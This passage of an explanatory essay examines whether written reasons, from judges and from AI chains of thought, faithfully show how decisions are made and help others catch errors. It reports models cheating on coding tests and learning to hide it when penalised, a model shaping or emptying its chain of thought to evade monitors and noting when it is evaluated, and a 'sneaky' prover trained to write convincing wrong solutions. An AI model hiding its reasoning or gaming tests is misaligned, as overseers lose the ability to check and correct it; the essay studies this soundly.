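A model can easily follow a hint without mentioning it, because following one takes almost no calculation. A harder task may force it to write more. A neural network usually produces each word or part of a word by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited calculation before it writes something. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input, much as a person needs paper to multiply 4,837 by 6,219. If most people get the wrong answer without paper, the written working is probably part of how they get the right one.

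Some safety researchers therefore think chains of thought can be useful even if models often fail the hint test. A model planning a complicated cyberattack would probably need to write out many steps, and another program could read them and raise an alarm. Young cites researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is not fully faithful.

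The argument applies only to the steps a model needs, and a chain of thought can contain many others. People may not be able to read even the necessary steps, which could be in a private shorthand or, as with an early version of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of languages. And as models improve, they can do more without writing anything down.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring chains of thought. They considered such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes. They worried that further training might make the chains of thought less readable, or that new designs might let models do long calculations without words. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works on each model and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release that model.

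### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and tried to work out what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The second model succeeded less often than it had with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were shorter, sometimes nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the second model needed. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more.

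In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Someone who read only the chain of thought would therefore have missed an influence that the answer disclosed. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in Young's study.

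Astra could also shape its chain of thought on request much better than earlier models. OpenAI told models to follow rules such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra complied with 60.9% of these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 with 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about something else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, yet Astra answered correctly. Recalling a name probably takes no written steps, so the text doesn't show how Astra did it.

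When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a chain of thought, the model could do far more than earlier models could under the same restriction. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, but it apparently couldn't hide its reasoning on tasks that required written steps. The argument from difficult tasks therefore still held for Astra, though it applied to fewer tasks.

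OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these findings came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It still concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their chains of thought.

Some outside experts worried about Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which pass numbers through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more calculation before it writes the next word. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were more concerned that other companies would copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

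### How training can spoil the evidence

A developer who finds "The professor thinks so, therefore I will choose that" in a chain of thought might lower the model's score in training whenever such a sentence appears. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer following professors, or by still following them but writing something else. Both would earn the same score, so the developer couldn't tell from the new text which had happened.

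In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which a model cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model openly described this in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

Rewarding a model for acknowledging hints has a similar problem, and Zaman and Srivastava warn against it. The model might learn to cite every hint, including those that made no difference to its answer. Michael Power saw hospitals respond to audits by producing good forms. Training could likewise improve how a chain of thought reads without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

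A model's stated reasons may leave out what matters even if its developer avoids training it to write misleading ones. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that nothing in Astra's training had put significant direct pressure on its chain of thought, but the model's control over that text still increased during training. Anthropic's 2025 study had also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more and more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

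### Looking at the numbers inside

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers that pass between its layers. One method converts these numbers, partway through the calculation, into a ranking of possible next words. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains of thought that never mentioned the professor and found that the hint had still left a trace in the calculation. Words connected with him ranked near the top in places, often where the model was starting a numbered step or writing "however".

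Another method uses a probe, a small program that learns to predict a model's final answer from the numbers the model computes internally. Young cites a 2026 study in which probes indicated that models' answers were often settled early and that the reasoning written afterwards had little effect on them.

Finding a trace of something in a model doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, because a model may represent information it doesn't use. Researchers can test for influence by altering the relevant numbers and checking whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava describe work by others that used this approach to reduce racial and gender bias in models' decisions. It can work even if the chain of thought mentions neither race nor gender.

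These methods work best when researchers already suspect a particular influence, such as race or a professor. They can't yet list everything that influenced an answer. Outsiders seldom have the weights of leading commercial models, so they can't use most of these methods on them. The genetic rules of Bouzinier and colleagues don't need such methods, because their record of steps is the decision process itself.

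### Retesting and cross-examination

The figures for people and models come from very different tasks, so they can't show which give more faithful reasons. But researchers can investigate models much more thoroughly. Young's experiment took 41,832 runs, and he paid $48.99 to have Claude judge 10,276 influenced answers. Nobody could do this with a parole board, because its members would remember earlier cases, get tired and guess what the researchers were looking for. A researcher can give a model the same prisoner's file a thousand times, change the prisoner's name or ethnicity in half the copies, and compare the decisions without relying on the model's stated reasons.

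This advantage is smaller if a model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting. Apollo therefore considered Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

We have other grounds to trust an official's stated reasons, because she has a reputation to protect and a lawyer can confront her with her own emails. Such evidence undermined the Commerce Secretary's explanation for wanting a citizenship question on the census.

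However, cross-examination works better against lies than against ignorance. Nisbett and Wilson asked the shoppers directly whether the position of the stockings had mattered, and the shoppers sincerely denied it. Further questioning would hardly have changed their answer. The researchers discovered the influence by comparing many people's choices, and they would discover such an influence in a model the same way.

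A man who has been refused parole can't make that comparison himself, because he has only one letter and can't run the software. The company that supplied the software can run it thousands of times, but such tests don't help him unless someone requires the company or the board to do them and publish the results. If a board member had written the letter, his lawyer could at least have asked her to defend it.

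## Whether reasons improve decisions and help others catch errors

A parole board's letter may leave out what swayed its members, but having to write it might still make them think harder before they decide, and reading it might help the prisoner's lawyer find a mistake afterwards. Psychologists and computer scientists have looked for both effects in people and in AI models.

### Expecting to be asked why

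In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave students the evidence from a criminal case and asked how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. The order shouldn't matter, but students who didn't have to justify their opinion tended to hold on to their first impression. Students told before reading that they would have to justify their opinion didn't show this bias. Those told only after reading were as biased as students who never had to justify anything.

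The forewarned students looked for objections while they were still making up their minds, which Tetlock describes as "preemptive self-criticism". In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that it is most likely to help if people know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions.

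Few workplaces meet all these conditions. "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," Tetlock told Government Executive (2017). *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model of what people do instead. If they know what the audience believes, they can save effort by agreeing with it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. In a simulated meeting reported in *Do the Right Thing*, being accountable sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to stress information that their colleagues and clients would accept over the most accurate information.

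By these standards, a trial judge is fairly well placed, because she knows from the start that she will have to give reasons and may not know which appeal judges will read them. A welfare officer whose manager is known to want fewer claims approved is worse placed. So is a judge who makes up her mind in the first hour of a trial, because by the time she writes her opinion she has a position to defend.

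Accountability can also make people less accurate when they are trying hard. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on American intelligence agencies, mention experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to facts that predicted very little. For example, someone estimating a student's grades from his hours of study might also consider his tennis, since ignoring a fact could look careless.

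Sometimes accountability only changes which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who have to judge which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence fits guilty and innocent countries equally well, so pressure can't help an analyst tell them apart. If her agency has just been blamed for missing a weapons programme, she will probably raise more alarms. She will then miss fewer programmes but accuse more innocent countries, without getting any better at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent.

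### Five strawberry jams

Writing down reasons can make a choice worse even without an audience. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students first listed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

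Wilson and Schooler thought that the students had given whatever reasons were easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam was, and then changed their minds to fit those reasons. Nguyen similarly argues that experts who must explain themselves to outsiders may stop using what they can't explain.

But students know little about judging jam. The magazine's tasters had presumably learned words for what they tasted and could have given good reasons. A lender who counts an applicant's late payments can also easily state that reason. The jam experiment is better evidence about a radiologist who feels uneasy about a mammogram and can't say why, though nobody has shown that writing reports makes radiologists worse.

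### Sympathy, precedent and the letter of the law

Unlike jams, which experts have ranked, legal cases seldom have an agreed right answer, so researchers usually measure whether judges follow the law or whether something irrelevant influences them.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant or the prosecution, and they varied the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned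 the defendant's character.

The defendant clearly influenced these judges even though they had to write reasons. The experiment can't show whether writing reasons reduced the influence, because all the judges had to do it. Spamann and Klöhn also had only 32 judges, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the one they found.

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) compared decisions made with and without stated reasons in four preregistered experiments, using cases in which the law and fairness conflict. Such a conflict would arise if a tenant with 30 days to appeal against an eviction filed a day late because she was in hospital. The rule would bar her appeal, but many people would want to allow it. Katz's summary of his research, Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, reports that people who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer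 to the formal rule.

That makes decisions more predictable, but the tenant might not call it an improvement. A legislature that distrusts its judges, as the French National Assembly did in 1790, would welcome the change. Someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules would see it as a drawback of requiring reasons. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because they measured how far people followed rules, not whether they decided correctly.

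Other measures besides requiring reasons can also affect how judges treat sympathetic people. In another of Katz's studies, sympathy for one side influenced how judges interpreted a law, but telling them to follow the plain meaning of the text significantly reduced this influence.

Language models respond differently to a requirement to give reasons. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored fairness when told to apply the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons had little effect on their decisions. These models are no longer the newest, but the result is a reason not to assume that a duty to give reasons will restrain software because it restrains people.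 A model that already follows the rule rigidly has little room to become more formal, and it has no professional reputation that an appeal court could damage.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same pattern in sentencing, comparing models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. The benchmark was the judges' average sentence, so a model could match it perfectly and still share any prejudice that most of the judges had.

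### Right answers that people couldn't check

AI developers can change how a model writes its reasons by changing what they reward in training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. They first trained a model on school-level maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got more answers right, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

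The researchers then gave solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. Excluding four people who did no better than guessing left 15,983 judgements. People could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the model before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems it often got wrong, where a checker is most useful.

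To fix this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a contest between two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, whether it is in its "helpful" role, where they should be correct, or its "sneaky" role, where they should be wrong. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the solutions from earlier rounds, including the wrong ones that earlier verifiers accepted.

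They wanted two properties from computer science. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Real models can only come close to either. The researchers had most success with a reward that depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score for the same problem. Suppose one solution scores 0.6 above average and another scores below it:

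| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover earns less for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing than for this convincing wrong one, so it can't do well just by getting the answer right.

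The sneaky prover's early solutions were often nonsense, but the later ones could contain just one small flaw. In one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The division should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. A reader can find the mistake by redoing the division, but if she saw only the answer "$100", she would have to solve the whole problem to check it.

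Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report about 60% correct for the prover and 80% for the other model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

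Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the prover eventually learned to write solutions that scored well although fewer than 20% of them were correct. A bank would make the same mistake if it trained a model to write refusal letters that customers accept but didn't check whether the refusals were right.

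This method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. School maths has plenty, but parole decisions don't.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. They penalised the translator for making wrong answers look convincing. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also had to keep the solver's answer but could replace its reasoning, much as a clerk may find better arguments for a decision the judge has already made.

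Newer models can have the same problem without any special training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. It gave two much weaker models progressively longer openings of each one and recorded how soon they could reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. The paper says that the best-performing models ranked lowest, but its ranking is more mixed, since Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first. Across all 12 models, greater accuracy was only weakly linked to less useful reasoning. In maths and logic, chains of thought that helped the weaker models also tended to be easier for them to verify, though this was less true for questions that depended on facts.

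That test used only problems that the large models had solved correctly, so it measured how well reasons convey right answers, but they can also convey wrong ones. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) describes giving one model's reasoning to another and checking whether the second reached the same conclusion. It usually did, even on common-sense questions with five options, where the two agreed about 80% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They agreed partly because the second model often knew the answer anyway. But a checker that simply follows the reasoning it is given provides little protection against errors.

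### A heat map beside the diagnosis

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying models either uses verification for training or assumes that whoever checks an answer does so correctly. Doctors don't always check AI answers correctly. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then received an AI model's predictions for some patients. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray, marking the areas the model supposedly relied on.

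For some patients, the researchers deliberately made the model biased. One version diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these predictions highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
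| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, and even that difference could have been chance. The results also fit a somewhat larger benefit or a small harm. Most of the clinicians who erred with the biased model still erred when the heat maps showed what its advice was supposedly based on.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons saw the heat maps last, so any benefit from looking at the scans again would have made the maps look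 more helpful.

The review judged only eight of its studies to have a low risk of bias, and some of those measured people's opinions of the explanations. One study randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to receive one of three kinds of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those whose explanations showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different result. In another study, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but neither result shows that the explanations helped anyone catch more mistakes.

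Other studies make explanations look better than they may be. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement its title describes, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so a participant who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing incorrect advice as well.

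Written explanations from language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a chatbot's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Also in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

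*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, views such explanations more favourably than Rudin or Babic and colleagues do. It accepts that they only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can still give users a working understanding of the model, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

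The claim that explanations improve accuracy is plausible when the model is right, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study gained slightly more from the model when it came with heat maps, but it has less support when the model is wrong. Accuracy trials don't test whether explanations help clinicians justify their decisions. A doctor may well find it useful to show a patient which part of a scan prompted a biopsy, but if the heat map marks the wrong place, she will unknowingly give the patient a false reason.

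Explanations occasionally help people reject bad advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, some participants were wrong on their own and received wrong AI predictions, but chose the right answer once they saw the AI's explanations. Suppose, for example, that an AI system reads a report and predicts a broken wrist, and its explanation highlights the word "fracture" in the sentence "There is no evidence of a fracture." A reader who had skimmed the report would see the mistake immediately.

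### Tracing a path through a maze

The highlighted sentence works because the reader can check it without redoing the whole task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with 731 people, many of whom had to find the way out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the suggestion, and explanations made little difference. In a hard maze, a highlighted route saved them a lot of work, because they only had to check whether the line crossed a wall. People who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

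Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in the same year that most AI explanations fail because they don't allow this kind of check. A heat map over the left lung shows a doctor where to look, but she must still decide whether there is pneumonia there. If a program explains that a prisoner is a high risk because he is 22 and has three earlier convictions, his lawyer can check both facts, but she can't tell from them whether he will reoffend. By contrast, a small program can check every step of a formal proof.

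Legal opinions fall between the two. A citation can be looked up in minutes, which is how the American lawyers found invented cases in judges' opinions. Deciding whether the judge believed the right witness may mean hearing both witnesses again. An appeal court can therefore catch a citation error much more easily than a mistake about which witness to believe, however full the judge's reasons are.

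Some checks also take skill. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct for only 20% of the mammograms and the most experienced for 45%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the radiologists had only their own judgement to check them against. But a beginner who couldn't recognise a spiculated margin wouldn't have gained much from an explanation that mentioned one.

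In the prover-verifier experiment, almost anyone could have solved the problems given enough time. The 45-second limit made illegible solutions harmful. Hospitals and courts also work under time limits. Emely Rosbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that pathologists who had correctly estimated the share of tumour cells in an image switched to a worse estimate in about 7% of cases after seeing wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

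An employer can make people think before they read an AI's reasons. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they had to make their own decision first, or wait for the suggestion, than when they simply saw it with an explanation, though they liked these arrangements less. A hospital could use the same methods to help its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, but this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

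The people affected by a decision can sometimes check it quickly without any training. A borrower refused credit over two late payments knows which bills she paid on time, and she has more incentive to check than anyone at the bank.
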